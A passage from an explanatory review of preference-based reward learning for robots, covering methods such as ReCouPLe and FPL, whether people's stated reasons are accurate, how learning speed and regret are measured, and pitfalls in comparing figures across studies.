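
φ∥ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ  
φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Multiplying each part by θ splits the reward the same way. In this simplified example, each vector has one number for size and one for redness. The reason "because it is larger" is (1, 0), and the task vector is (1, 1).

| Box the arm picks up | Vector | Reward along the reason | Remaining reward | Total |
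|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | (0.9, 1.0) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Small blue | (0.2, 0.0) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Large blue | (0.9, 0.0) | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Small red | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

If the training data contain only the first two boxes, ordinary Bradley–Terry training has little left to correct, since its loss is already down to 0.17. But this reward function ranks the small red box above the large blue one. ReCouPLe adds pressure to fix that through three terms:

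- **Reason loss.** This is the Bradley–Terry loss calculated from the reward along the reason alone. Here it is 0.40, and it falls as size explains more of the choice.
- **Consistency loss.** This discourages the remainder from explaining the choice. It comes in two versions, described below.
- **Ratio penalty.** This applies when the reward along the reason exceeds a set share of the total. It stops the network from putting the whole reward into that one direction.

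In *ReCouPLe-EC*, the consistency loss is the squared difference between the two remainders, which is (1.0 − 0.0)² = 1 here. Training shrinks it by making the network ignore colour. *ReCouPLe-IC* is more lenient and only pushes the difference along the reason to be larger than the difference in the remainder:

loss = ln(1 + exp(−(difference along the reason − difference in the remainder))) + ordinary Bradley–Terry loss

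In the example, the differences are 0.7 and 1.0, so the loss is 0.85 + 0.17 = 1.02.

The strict version, ReCouPLe-EC, suits tasks in which one or two reasons explain nearly every choice. It can do harm when people care about several things at once. Suppose a user picks a run that is both quicker and farther from the pan, but mentions only the pan. ReCouPLe-EC is meant to give the difference in speed no weight, while ReCouPLe-IC lets it count, but less than the distance from the pan.

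### Swapping the colours

To test for causal confusion, Hwang and colleagues built simulated tasks in which an arm must handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in tasks where the arm had to pick up or pull it, and always blue in tasks where the arm had to place or push it. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured reward accuracy, where guessing would score about 50%. In the first experiment, the methods learned two tasks from 1,000 comparisons each.

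| Method | Pick, colours swapped | Place, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, one task at a time | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, both tasks together | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Reasons as an extra Bradley–Terry loss | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 63.3% | 80.7% |

The method in the third row adapts the approach of Peng and colleagues to free-form sentences. It received the same reasons as ReCouPLe but gained almost nothing from them, so how the algorithm used the reasons mattered more than having them. Removing the consistency loss from ReCouPLe lowered its average accuracy with swapped colours from 87% to 73%.

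The opposite colours in the two tasks were probably essential as well. The language model supplies the meaning of "larger" in text, but the trainable network has to learn from the comparisons which part of a robot's observations shows size. The larger cube was red in one task and blue in the other, so only size fitted the same reason in both. If it had been red in both tasks, the network could have linked "larger" to redness. A user who teaches a single task in one kitchen may not provide such a contrast.

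The advantage was less consistent with four tasks. ReCouPLe-EC scored higher than training on comparisons alone on Pick (77% against 71%) but lower on Pull (86% against 91%). Policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards still succeeded more often than those trained with the competing methods' rewards.

The gap was widest with camera images, where colour is easy to detect. Training on one task at a time gave an accuracy of 17% on Pick after the swap, so the reward function depended mostly on colour. ReCouPLe-EC scored 71% with two tasks and 96% with four.

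Adding more comparisons did not make up for the lack of reasons. On Pick, ReCouPLe-EC reached 73% with 200 queries per task, while comparisons alone reached 69% with 2,000. This is some of the clearest evidence that words can reduce the number of queries needed, but the task was designed so that comparisons would be misleading. The reduction could be much smaller where qualities vary independently.

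Users may not need to explain every choice. ReCouPLe-EC still scored 78% on Pick with reasons on 25% of the pairs, and 77% with reasons on half of them. Such small reversals are expected with three training runs per result. Replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases, including "smaller cube is not picked", raised accuracy from 82% to 87%.

### Carrying reasons over to a new task

Reasons such as "lifts puck cleanly" apply to many tasks, so a robot might reuse what it has learned about them. Hwang and colleagues used 2,000 comparisons per task to train reward functions on three simulated tasks: pushing a puck, pushing it around a wall, and carrying it over a wall. They then tested the reward functions on carrying a puck with no wall, without any new comparisons.

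Comparisons alone gave an accuracy of 54.7% on the new task, close to guessing. ReCouPLe-EC reached 66.3% and ReCouPLe-IC 62.7%. Policies trained on the new task with ReCouPLe's rewards also did better than those trained with the baselines. At 66% accuracy, the reward function still misranks about one pair in three, and the test set had only 100 pairs per task. On pushing around a wall, one of the training tasks, both versions did worse than the baselines, with 84% and 82% against 89% and 90%.

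All of these experiments were in simulation, with a program giving the feedback instead of people. The program used a known reward to choose the better run and picked a reason according to how much each part of that reward had contributed. Real users may give vaguer reasons or mention a quality that had little to do with their choice.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 350 pairs of runs in a two-dimensional driving simulator. For each pair, they chose the better run and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". A network learned to predict both the choice and the ticked reasons. Adding the network's learned reward to a hand-written reward raised the share of successful runs from 67.5% to 77.5%.

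That improvement does not show how much the reasons contributed, because the other policy was trained only on the hand-written reward, without choices or reasons. Nayak and colleagues' training objective also penalises large or rapidly changing rewards, which requires no extra feedback and may explain part of the gain.

### One choice for each quality

Even with a reason, the user still has to decide which run is better overall. This is hard if one run is quicker and the other safer. In June 2026, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people avoid the decision by comparing the runs on one *preference axis* at a time. The method, known as FPL, works as follows:

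1. An annotator watches two complete runs side by side and names the qualities worth comparing, such as "speed" or "hygiene".
2. For each quality, the annotator picks the better run or marks the two as equal. Training ignores the ties.
3. A vision-language model learns to score runs on any named quality. It receives the video and a question such as "What is the score for speed?"
4. The researchers choose a short list of qualities, and the model scores every recorded run on each of them.
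5. A policy learns to imitate all the runs, with each run's scores included in its instructions.
6. When the robot is in use, someone asks for the scores they want, usually high ones.

The reward model's loss is the Bradley–Terry loss added up over the qualities:

loss = −Σₖ ln P(run chosen on quality k, given the name of quality k)

Because the model takes the quality's name as input, it can treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same. The software then rescales the scores so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. If the recorded runs have an average speed score of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, a run that scores 7 gets the label "speed: 1.5".

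The policy can therefore learn from flawed runs. A run in which the robot rushes the spoon across the pan is still an example of fast movement, and its low safety score marks what was wrong with it. The researchers can repeat the cycle with runs from the improved policy.

Torne and colleagues tested FPL on a physical Franka arm. They compared it with *filtered imitation*, which copies the original demonstrations plus the robot's successful runs, and with two versions of learning from a single overall choice per pair of runs. One version used as many pairs as FPL. The other used more pairs, to match the number of labels FPL got from several questions per pair. Each entry is a success rate over 20 trials.

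| Task | Filtered imitation | Overall choice, same pairs | Overall choice, more pairs | FPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 65% | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Put toast on a plate | 30% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 25% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 29% | 43% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 33% | 34% | 75% |

The paper's headline gain of 38 percentage points, from 37% to 75%, is for the four physical tasks and is measured against filtered imitation, which uses no preferences. The gain over single choices is slightly larger, at 41 or 42 points.

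The bowl task gives FPL a built-in advantage. FPL's axes included one for each bowl, so the user could request a bowl by asking for a high score on its axis, while a score for overall quality cannot indicate which bowl the user wants. Without this task, FPL still averages 73%, compared with 40% for filtered imitation and 39% for single choices with more pairs, although the individual figures are uncertain with 20 trials per task.

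Matching the number of labels makes the result more convincing because it rules out the possibility that FPL did better only because it collected more answers. For the shorts, an exact match would have cost too much, so the researchers instead spent more time collecting single choices than collecting FPL's labels. FPL takes less time per label because several labels share the same viewing time, but that does not show whether it takes less time per pair.

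### Freely named or just separate?

Annotators named their own qualities only in the toast task. They gave 1,477 answers for 295 pairs of runs, about five per pair, using 41 labels. The researchers sorted these labels into six topics, and the policy eventually used five qualities: speed, smoothness, hygiene, quality of plating and damage to the toast. In the other three physical tasks, the researchers chose the qualities in advance.

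The variety of labels shows that people judge a simple task by many standards. A designer might have left hygiene off a preset list, but it mattered because the robot sometimes picked up the toast with its gripper instead of the spatula. The experiments do not compare freely chosen qualities with a good preset list, so they cannot show how much it helped to let people choose their own.

The simulated experiments did not use language. The reward model had a separate output for each preset quality and did not read the qualities' names, so any advantage in those tests comes from asking about the qualities separately. MAPL had also done better when its AI model judged a walking robot's qualities separately.

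In one simulated task, the arm had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order without dropping them. FPL succeeded in 84% of attempts, with a standard error of 9 points. Training on single overall choices gave a success rate of 73% with the same number of pairs, and 79%, with a standard error of 6 points, with the same number of labels. The difference between 84% and 79% is too small to be conclusive over three training runs.

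Success on this task also depended heavily on how the policy was trained. When the researchers averaged FPL's scores into one number and used it to weight the runs for imitation, success fell to 18%. Including scores in the policy's instructions worked far better, even with only one overall score.

FPL had a clearer advantage when the robot had to combine behaviours. In a second task, the recordings showed an arm putting a nut on a left-hand peg both quickly and slowly, but on a right-hand peg only slowly. With separate scores for speed and choice of peg, FPL learned to use the right-hand peg quickly, finishing in 253 steps on average. The policy trained on a matching number of overall choices succeeded in 95% of attempts but took 392 steps, so it had learned the task but not the faster way of doing it.

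Keeping qualities separate leaves open how to trade one for another. Basu and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues both end up with a single reward function, which determines how much speed is worth giving up for safety. FPL learns only which runs are faster and which are safer, so someone has to set the target scores. If no recorded run is both very fast and very safe, asking for both may require behaviour unlike any the policy was trained on. Torne and colleagues list choosing these scores automatically as future work.

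### Do people know their own reasons?

All the methods that ask people for a reason rely on the stated reason being the real one. Psychologists have long doubted that it is. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position, and the reasons they gave were based on differences that did not exist.

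Wu ran a similar test with the kind of comparison used to train chatbots. Fifty online participants chose the better of two AI-written replies and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly swapped in the rejected reply before asking for the explanation. Participants did not report 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected reply. Other explanations still matched the original choice or were too vague to match either reply.

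These results show that a fluent, confident explanation is weak evidence about what caused a choice, but not that people's explanations are usually wrong when nobody has tampered with the options. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports much better self-knowledge. Participants chose between options with several attributes, then estimated how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these estimates and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies.

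The two findings are compatible because they come from different tasks. People seem to do better when the attributes are easy to see, as when they compare products by price and size, than when they react to an unfamiliar text or to identical things. Judging robot videos could resemble either kind of task. "It went over the pan" describes something anyone can see, while "it looked careful" may refer to a mixture of speed, distance and smoothness that the user could not separate.

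A false reason can do more damage than no reason. Suppose a user dislikes a run because the motor is noisy but gives the run's speed as the reason. ReCouPLe-EC would then train the robot to attribute the choice to speed and ignore any difference in noise. A plain comparison would have left noise as a possible explanation.

FPL depends less on this kind of self-knowledge. An annotator who says which run was faster is describing the video, and a designer can check the answer by timing the runs. But people can still list qualities that have little effect on their preferences, or leave out one that matters a lot. As a safeguard, methods that need reasons can let users give none when they are unsure, as Basu and colleagues did. ReCouPLe's results with reasons on a quarter of the pairs suggest that this need not reduce accuracy much.

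## What it means to learn faster

Bıyık's claim that robots learn almost twice as fast from language as from comparisons specifies the cost, which is wall-clock time. It does not specify what the robots got better at, or how good they had to be before the clock stopped. Anyone who calls one method faster than another has to make three choices:

- **What improves.** This could be the loss on held-out answers, reward accuracy, the true reward of the trajectory that the learned reward ranks highest, the policy's average return, its success rate or a user's rating.
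- **What the improvement is counted against.** The usual options are queries, labels, minutes of a person's time and steps of robot movement.
- **How to summarise the learning curve.** Researchers report the level reached with a fixed feedback budget, the queries needed to reach a threshold, the area under the curve (AUC) or the cumulative regret.

### Two curves and several winners

Suppose users rate a robot from 1 to 5 after every five queries, and the robot learns by method A or method B.

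| Queries | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating with A | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Rating with B | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The area under a curve is the sum of the areas between neighbouring ratings. Each of these is the average of the two ratings multiplied by the five queries between them. For A, the total is 5 × (3.3 + 3.7 + 3.85) = 54.25. The table assumes that a query takes 30 seconds with A and 60 seconds with B.

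| Measure | A | B | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after 10 queries | 3.6 | 3.2 | A |
| Rating after 20 queries | 3.9 | 4.4 | B |
| Queries to reach a rating of 3.5 | about 9 | about 12 | A |
| Queries to reach a rating of 4 | Not reached | 15 | B |
| Area from 5 to 20 queries | 54.25 | 52 | A |
| Rating after ten minutes | 3.9 | 3.2 | A |

The curves cross after about 13 queries, at a rating of about 3.7. A reaches any threshold below that rating first, and B reaches any threshold above it first. The area under each curve depends on when the experiment ends. If both ratings stayed at their final level for another five queries, B would have the larger area, at 74 to A's 73.75.

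The rate of learning is also different from the level a method finally reaches. After 10 queries, A has reached 92% of its final rating and B only 73%, so A levels off sooner, but at a lower rating. B gains more than A in every interval after the first five queries. A's early lead may come from what the robot knew before the first query, such as the meaning of phrases. If so, the lead is weak evidence of how much the robot learns from each answer.

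Learning speed is easiest to understand as the quality of the learned reward after a fixed number of queries. Merker and colleagues measured this after 10 queries in a study with 12 people, and found that explaining the questions improved it. That result is useful to someone with time for 10 queries, but the improvement could be larger or smaller after 50.

Learning speed is hard to measure by a threshold when some runs never reach it. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) deals with systems whose behaviour a person must physically experience before comparing it, so every query is demanding. It measures speed by the number of queries needed before the learned preferences are wrong on only 10% of held-out pairs. If a simulated run has not reached that error rate after 1,000 queries, the researchers fit a logarithmic curve to its errors and extend the curve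 until it crosses 10%.

This avoids dropping the slowest runs, which would make a method that often fails look better than it is. But a falling logarithmic curve never levels off. If a run's error were 20% after 100 queries and 15% after 1,000, the curve would reach 10% at 10,000 queries, even if the real error stayed at 15%. The researchers use the extended curves only for this summary, and their learning-curve plots show only observed errors.

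### When one measure improves and another gets worse

On both tasks in Hirota and colleagues' simulations, the comparison method's cross-entropy kept improving as the method received more answers, but the true reward of the trajectory it ranked highest fell.

They explain that cross-entropy measures how well a learned reward predicts a user's preferences on average, over many pairs, while picking the best trajectory depends on which one the reward ranks highest. Suppose there are ten trajectories, which form 45 pairs. One learned reward moves the sixth-best trajectory to the top and ranks the rest correctly. It gets five pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 89%, but the robot picks a mediocre trajectory. Another learned reward reverses the order of the five worst trajectories and ranks the rest correctly. It gets ten pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 78%, but the robot picks the best trajectory.

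Cross-entropy can improve without any change in the ranking. If a learned reward assigns returns of 3 and 2 to two runs and the user picks the first, the loss is 0.31. Doubling both returns cuts the loss to 0.13, but the robot still picks the same run.

Phrases beat comparisons on both of Hirota and colleagues' measures. The comparison method learned slowly when measured by cross-entropy, but got worse when measured by the run it picked. A ratio such as "twice as fast" makes little sense for the second measure, because a falling curve may never reach its rival's level.

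### What a query costs

One query may require a click and another a ranking of five videos. To account for this, *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) converts feedback into *interaction units*, where ranking k items counts as k units. If a user ranks five items, the learning curve stays flat for five units and then jumps. The researchers also timed participants in a user study to check whether the units matched the work involved.

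Learning speed can be measured more directly in seconds. *Beyond Labels* (2026) describes a method that picks questions by information gained per second. In the researchers' tests with words, the time people took to select one item from a set grew roughly linearly with the size of the set, but varied a lot between answers.

The information in a selection grows more slowly than that. Suppose an answer takes 2 seconds plus 1 second per option, all options are equally likely, and people make no mistakes.

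| Options | Most bits per answer | Seconds | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 4 | 18 | 0.22 |

Sixteen options give the most bits per query, but fewer bits per second than two options. If each option were a 10-second video of a robot instead of a word, three options would give the most bits per second. The higher limit in bits per query for phrases is therefore an advantage only if it outweighs any extra time the user spends thinking and typing.

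Torne and colleagues report that their annotators worked about 50% faster when they compared runs on several named qualities than when they gave one overall choice. More exactly, they produced labels 1.85 times as fast. The speed-up is per label, because annotators give several labels for each viewing. A pair with five labels, roughly the number in the toast task, would take about 2.7 times as long as a pair with a single choice.

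On these tasks, the new method's named qualities worked better than single choices even when the single choices took more of people's time. The baseline with the same number of pairs took less time than the new method, so that comparison alone can't rule out extra time as the reason for the new method's lead. The baselines with a matching number of labels took more time than the new method and still did worse, for both the toast and the shorts. For the toast, that baseline needed 1,492 single choices, which would have taken nearly twice as long as the new method's labels.

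Time does not measure effort, either. In a study by Merker and colleagues, people who taught a robot rated the physical demand of comparisons at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 for demonstrations in which they moved the arm by hand.

The time spent on labels also excludes the time spent running the robot. For the toast task, Torne and colleagues also used 148 demonstrations and 128 recorded robot runs. Someone has to supervise a physical robot and put the toast back after each run, which may take longer than answering the questions. A method that needs half as many labels but twice as many robot runs could take its user longer.

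### Counting corrections until success

For language corrections, a natural measure is how many a person gives before the robot succeeds. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024), which studies robots that receive reward code from a language model, defines *teachability* as the average number of messages a person sends before success. The average covers only successful sessions, which can make a better model look slower. In a test on a physical robot dog, the original model learned to hop in one session out of four, and that session took two messages. The fine-tuned model succeeded in all four, so its average included the harder sessions and rose to 2.3 messages.

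Another measure is the total number of messages people send for each success, including messages in sessions that fail. Failed sessions with the original model lasted five to six messages on average. If failed sessions averaged 5.5 messages with every model, the totals for unfamiliar tasks would be as follows.

| Model | Messages per successful session | Sessions that succeeded | Messages per success, counting failures |
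|---|---|---|---|
| Original PaLM 2 | 2.4 | 39.4% | 10.9 |
| Trained to predict the final code | 1.6 | 59.4% | 5.4 |
| Language Model Predictive Control | 1.9 | 66.3% | 4.7 |

By this estimate, fine-tuning more than halves the work per success, while the count from successful sessions falls only from 2.4 to 1.9. The two fine-tuned models also rank in the opposite order on the two measures.

Liang, Xia and colleagues avoid the problem in their main plot, which shows the share of all sessions that succeed within one message, two messages and so on. The model trained to predict the final code leads after one message, but the other fine-tuned model leads from the second onwards, so which one is faster depends on whether the user is willing to correct the robot.

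*Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) reports successes and corrections separately. Seventeen volunteers pressed keys to correct a simulated robot arm as it moved, teaching it to get around an obstacle. One algorithm used only the direction of each correction, while an older one also used its size, which depended on how long the person held the key. A round failed if the robot had not done the task after 20 corrections.

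With direction alone, 98% of rounds succeeded, and the successful rounds took 3.66 corrections on average. With direction and size, 80% succeeded, and the successful rounds took 11.21 on average. Leaving failed rounds out of these averages cannot explain why the direction-only algorithm needed fewer corrections, because it also failed less often. A second game, with a simulated drone, gave similar results.

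This is encouraging for phrases such as "move farther from the pan", which also give a direction but no amount. According to Jin and colleagues, people find it hard to choose the right amount, especially when the robot is already close to the desired motion and a large correction overshoots. But the volunteers pressed keys that the software could interpret exactly, so the study does not test whether a robot can extract a direction from a sentence.

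A low phrase count is also ambiguous when the teacher decides when to stop. In Hirota and colleagues' first user study, people gave phrases until they were satisfied, up to a maximum of ten. Someone who stops after six may like the result, be tired, or have decided that the robot will not improve. The maximum also limits what the count can show, since a person who reaches ten might have needed 30.

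Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, ran into this problem with simulated teachers, which stepped in only when a small robot car chose a bad enough action. The car's loss fell almost to zero when the teacher wanted it to avoid doors. With a teacher that wanted it to avoid stairs and chairs, the loss stayed at about 20 even though corrections became less frequent. The researchers concluded that this teacher's threshold for stepping in was too loose.

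They then varied the threshold. Stricter teachers gave more corrections and got better driving. With the loosest teacher, the car followed its path without regard to the stairs or the chairs. It also received the fewest corrections, so it would have counted as the fastest learner if speed were measured by the number of corrections. Adding random errors to the feedback also increased the number of corrections but made the driving worse, so a high count can come from either a strict teacher or an unreliable one.

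The same experiments included an early comparison between choices and a rough stand-in for language. The teacher could name a better action, choose between the car's action and a random one, or give rough advice that stood for phrases such as "avoid doors". Naming a better action consistently took the fewest corrections. Whether choices or rough advice took fewer corrections varied by task.

### What mathematical guarantees promise

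Cumulative regret adds up everything the robot loses while it learns. In the version that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use, the robot runs two policies in each round so that a person can compare them. The regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Σ (best possible return − average return of the round's two policies)

They prove that, with high probability, the regret of one of their algorithms grows only about as fast as the square root of T, the number of rounds. If the bound is 10√T points, the total loss is at most 100 points after 100 rounds, or 1 point per round, and at most 200 points after 400 rounds, or half a point per round. Halving the bound on the average loss therefore takes four times as many rounds.

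Low total regret does not guarantee that the *last* policy is good. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore also measure *suboptimality*, the gap between the best possible average return and the final policy's. Another version of their algorithm only explores. Its regret may keep growing at a constant rate because it tries poor policies by design, but its final policy is close to optimal. This version would suit training in a simulator, where failures do little harm, but low regret matters more in a kitchen, where every bad run may spill something.

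A *sample-complexity bound* gives the amount of data that is enough to get within a chosen distance ε of the best return. Ren and Xie derive such bounds for learning from a fixed set of recordings. If each run has H steps and one numerical score for the whole run, the number of runs needed grows as

H⁴ / ε²

Doubling the length of the task multiplies the requirement by 16, and halving ε multiplies it by 4. Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth in the worst case. When rewards are given at every step, the best known lower limit grows as H³ / ε², so they attribute the extra factor of H to scoring a whole run with one number. The requirement grows at the same rate for comparisons as for scores, apart from factors that depend on how people choose.

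These formulas describe rates of growth, but they leave out constants that can be very large. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' bound for their exploring algorithm includes a factor κ, which measures how little a person's choices reveal when one run is far better than the other. κ is about 5 if two returns can differ by at most 1, and about 22,000 if they can differ by up to 10. The number of rounds in the bound grows in proportion to κ. It also grows with the cube of the number of features, so doubling the features multiplies it by eight.

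The guarantees also depend on assumptions. Both papers assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry model. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that an existing algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward. They do not count the robot steps that this algorithm uses. Ren and Xie assume that their recordings cover what the best policy would do.

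Jin and colleagues' guarantee is easier to turn into a number. Each correction rules out at least a fixed share of the possible weights, so the algorithm needs at most

K = r ln(R/ε) / −ln(1 − 1/r)

corrections, where r is the number of weights, R is the largest value a weight can have and ε is the accuracy required. For a simulated arm with five weights between 0 and 4 and an accuracy of 0.1, K is 83. The volunteers taught a similar arm to avoid an obstacle with fewer than four corrections on average. The bound covers the worst case and requires accurate weights, but the volunteers needed only one good motion.

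Such upper bounds cannot show whether a robot learns faster from language or from comparisons. If one method needs at most 1,000 queries and another at most 500, the first may still need only 50 in practice. Schmittle and colleagues put different kinds of feedback into one formula, in which regret grows at most as √T / α. Here α measures how well the feedback reflects what the teacher wants, and halving it doubles the bound. But nobody can calculate α in practice, so the formula cannot be used to rank language against comparisons.

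### Converging quickly on the wrong reward

A robot can settle on a reward quickly even if the reward is wrong. Jin and colleagues showed this in a simulation where the robot had to swing up a pendulum. The older kind of algorithm, which uses the size of each correction, settled on the wrong weights. Its regret and its distance from the desired trajectory still fell to zero, because the wrong weights happened to produce the right motion. This would not matter to a user who only wants that motion, but the same weights might fail from a different starting position.

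Larger corrections made this algorithm learn faster at first. With the largest size tested, however, its errors rose sharply after about 30 corrections because the corrections had begun to overshoot. If the experiment had stopped at 30 corrections, the largest size would have ranked first.

The robot's own certainty is an even less reliable measure. Suppose the robot is choosing between two rewards, one that counts distance from the pan double and one that counts speed double, and it assumes that people mention what matters most to them. If under each reward it expects the matching phrase 73% of the time and the other phrase 27%, hearing "farther from the pan" multiplies the odds in favour of distance by 2.7, and hearing "faster" divides them by the same amount.

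Now suppose the user cares more about speed but mentions the pan 60% of the time, because a spoon above a hot pan is easy to notice. After 20 phrases, 12 of them about the pan, the odds are about 53 to 1 in favour of the wrong reward. After 40 phrases, they are more than 2,800 to 1. The robot learns very quickly if learning is measured by the fall in its uncertainty, but more phrases of the same kind only make it more certain of the wrong reward. Asking the user to choose between a fast run near the pan and a slower one farther away would provide evidence against that reward, because this user would usually pick the fast run.

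## Comparing results from different studies

Hwang and colleagues report rewards up to 1.5 times as accurate, Torne and colleagues a gain of 38 percentage points, and Kompatscher and colleagues 86.7% more preferences in the same time. These figures measure different things, so ranking them would not show which kind of feedback trains robots fastest.

| Figure | What it measures | Who taught | Size of the test | Baseline |
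|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.9% higher (Yang and colleagues) | Survey scores for teaching with phrases | Volunteers | 10 people | Choices between random pairs |
| 11.3% less (Yang and colleagues) | Time per query | The same volunteers | 10 people | Choices between random pairs |
| 8.31% higher (Hirota and colleagues) | Survey scores for phrases about selected runs | Other volunteers | 10 people | Phrases about random runs |
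| 38 points higher (Torne and colleagues) | Success rate of the policy | Human annotators on the physical tasks | 4 physical and 2 simulated tasks | Methods that learn from success alone or from one overall choice per pair |
| 86.7% more (Kompatscher and colleagues) | Preferences derived in 21 minutes | People who work with reinforcement learning | 10 people | Ordinary pairs |
| 69.34% higher (Kompatscher and colleagues) | Rescaled final reward of the policy | A program | 6 tasks, 5 training runs each | Ordinary pairs |
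| Up to 1.5 times (Hwang and colleagues) | Reward accuracy after a swap of colours | A program | 3 training runs | Comparisons without reasons |

Only the first two figures come from a test of phrases against choices, and the same ten people produced both. The 8.31% comes from comparing phrases with other phrases. In Kompatscher and colleagues' experiments, nobody gave the robot any words. Torne and colleagues report a 38-point gain across all six tasks, but that equals the rise from 37% to 75% on the four physical tasks, where the baseline was filtered imitation.

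To compare a figure from one study with a figure from another, five things have to match:

- the task, including whatever the robot learned before the first query
- the outcome, such as reward accuracy, success rate or a user's rating
- the unit of feedback, such as a query, a label or a minute of someone's time
- the teacher, who may be a person or a program and may make more or fewer mistakes
- the care that went into tuning the baseline

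No two rows of the table match on all five.

### One result, several percentages

The figure of 1.5 comes from a test in which, after the colours changed, ordinary comparisons had an accuracy of 54% and comparisons with reasons had 82%. This difference can correctly be described as a gain of 28 percentage points, 1.5 times the accuracy, 61% fewer errors, or, since guessing scores 50%, an eightfold increase in the lead over guessing, from 4 points to 32.

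The words "up to" also matter, because the ratio varies with the task and the reward function used for comparison. The 54% is for a reward function that learned one task at a time. Compared with one that learned both tasks together, the ratio falls to 1.4. For placing the larger cube, the ratio is 1.1 compared with either reward function.

A harder test can make the ratio much larger. In another experiment by Hwang and colleagues, the background colour showed which runs were preferred during training. On one task, the preferred runs had a blue background and the rejected ones a grey one, and on a second task it was the other way round. The researchers then swapped the colours.

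| Method | Pushing a puck | Pushing it around a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task at a time | 23.3% | 11.3% |
| Comparisons, both tasks together | 36.7% | 22.7% |
| Reasons, strict version (ReCouPLe-EC) | 71.3% | 76.0% |
| Reasons, lenient version (ReCouPLe-IC) | 79.3% | 90.0% |

On the second task, the reward function trained with reasons was eight times as accurate as the one trained on single-task comparisons. This ratio mostly reflects how misleading the researchers made the test. The function trained on comparisons was only 11.3% accurate because it had learned the background very well, and reversing its answers would give 88.7%. The lenient version beat the strict one on this task, although the strict one had done better with the cubes, so even the ranking of two closely related methods depends on the task.

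Survey scores have a different problem, because a scale from 1 to 5 has no natural zero. Suppose comparisons average 3.0 and phrases average 3.72, which is 24% higher. If the same people had given the same answers on a scale from 0 to 4, the averages would be 2.0 and 2.72, and phrases would be 36% higher.

Times and rates are easier to convert. Taking 11.3% less time per query lets a person answer 12.7% more queries in an hour. Producing 86.7% more preferences in the same time means spending 46% less time on each. Even in the same form, the first figure is for phrases that a person typed, while the second is for pairs that software derived from a choice between groups.

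The 69.34% is harder to interpret. It averages six simulated tasks on which the gain from comparing groups varied enormously.

| Task | Final reward, ordinary pairs | Final reward, groups picked by a simulated user | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 | 2,053 | +68% |
| HalfCheetah | 579 | 1,269 | +119% |
| Walker | 92 | 603 | +555% |
| Reacher | −280 | −202 | No meaningful percentage |
| MountainCar | 18,059 | 18,259 | +1% |
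| GridWorld | 762 | 770 | +1% |

Before averaging the rewards, Kompatscher and colleagues rescaled them so that the middle half of the results ran from 0 to 1. They report that groups picked by a simulated user scored 69.34% higher than ordinary pairs, groups picked by the algorithm scored 41.3% higher than ordinary pairs, and the simulated user's groups scored 28.04% higher than the algorithm's. The last figure is exactly the first minus the second. If each were an ordinary percentage increase over the method it names, the last would be about 20%. The figures may be differences on the rescaled axis, in which case 69.34% means about 0.69 of the width of the middle half, or all three may be percentages of the score for ordinary pairs. Reading 69.34% to mean that robots earned 69% more reward could be wrong on most of the tasks.

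### Programs that stand in for people

Many results on comparisons come from simulated teachers, because a program can answer thousands of questions in seconds and its true reward is known. The simplest kind always picks the clip with the higher return. PEBBLE's 1,400 answers came from a teacher like this, so they contain none of the errors people make when they misclick or get bored.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, proposed a common test with less perfect teachers. Their program starts from the ideal teacher and changes one setting at a time:

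| Teacher | Setting | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None changed | Always picks the higher return |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Follows the Bradley–Terry formula |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Minimum return above 0 | Discards the question if neither clip reaches the minimum |
| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 | Calls the clips equal if their returns differ by less than the threshold |
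| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives the end of a clip more weight than the beginning |

The short-sighted teacher scores a clip of H steps by

score = Σ γ^(H−t) × r(s_t, a_t)

The last step counts in full, a step 10 earlier counts for 35%, and a step 30 earlier counts for 4%. Suppose an arm takes 10 steps per second and passes over the pan 3 seconds before the clip ends. A 5-point penalty at that step lowers the score by only 0.2 points, so this teacher may prefer a clip that begins dangerously and ends well.

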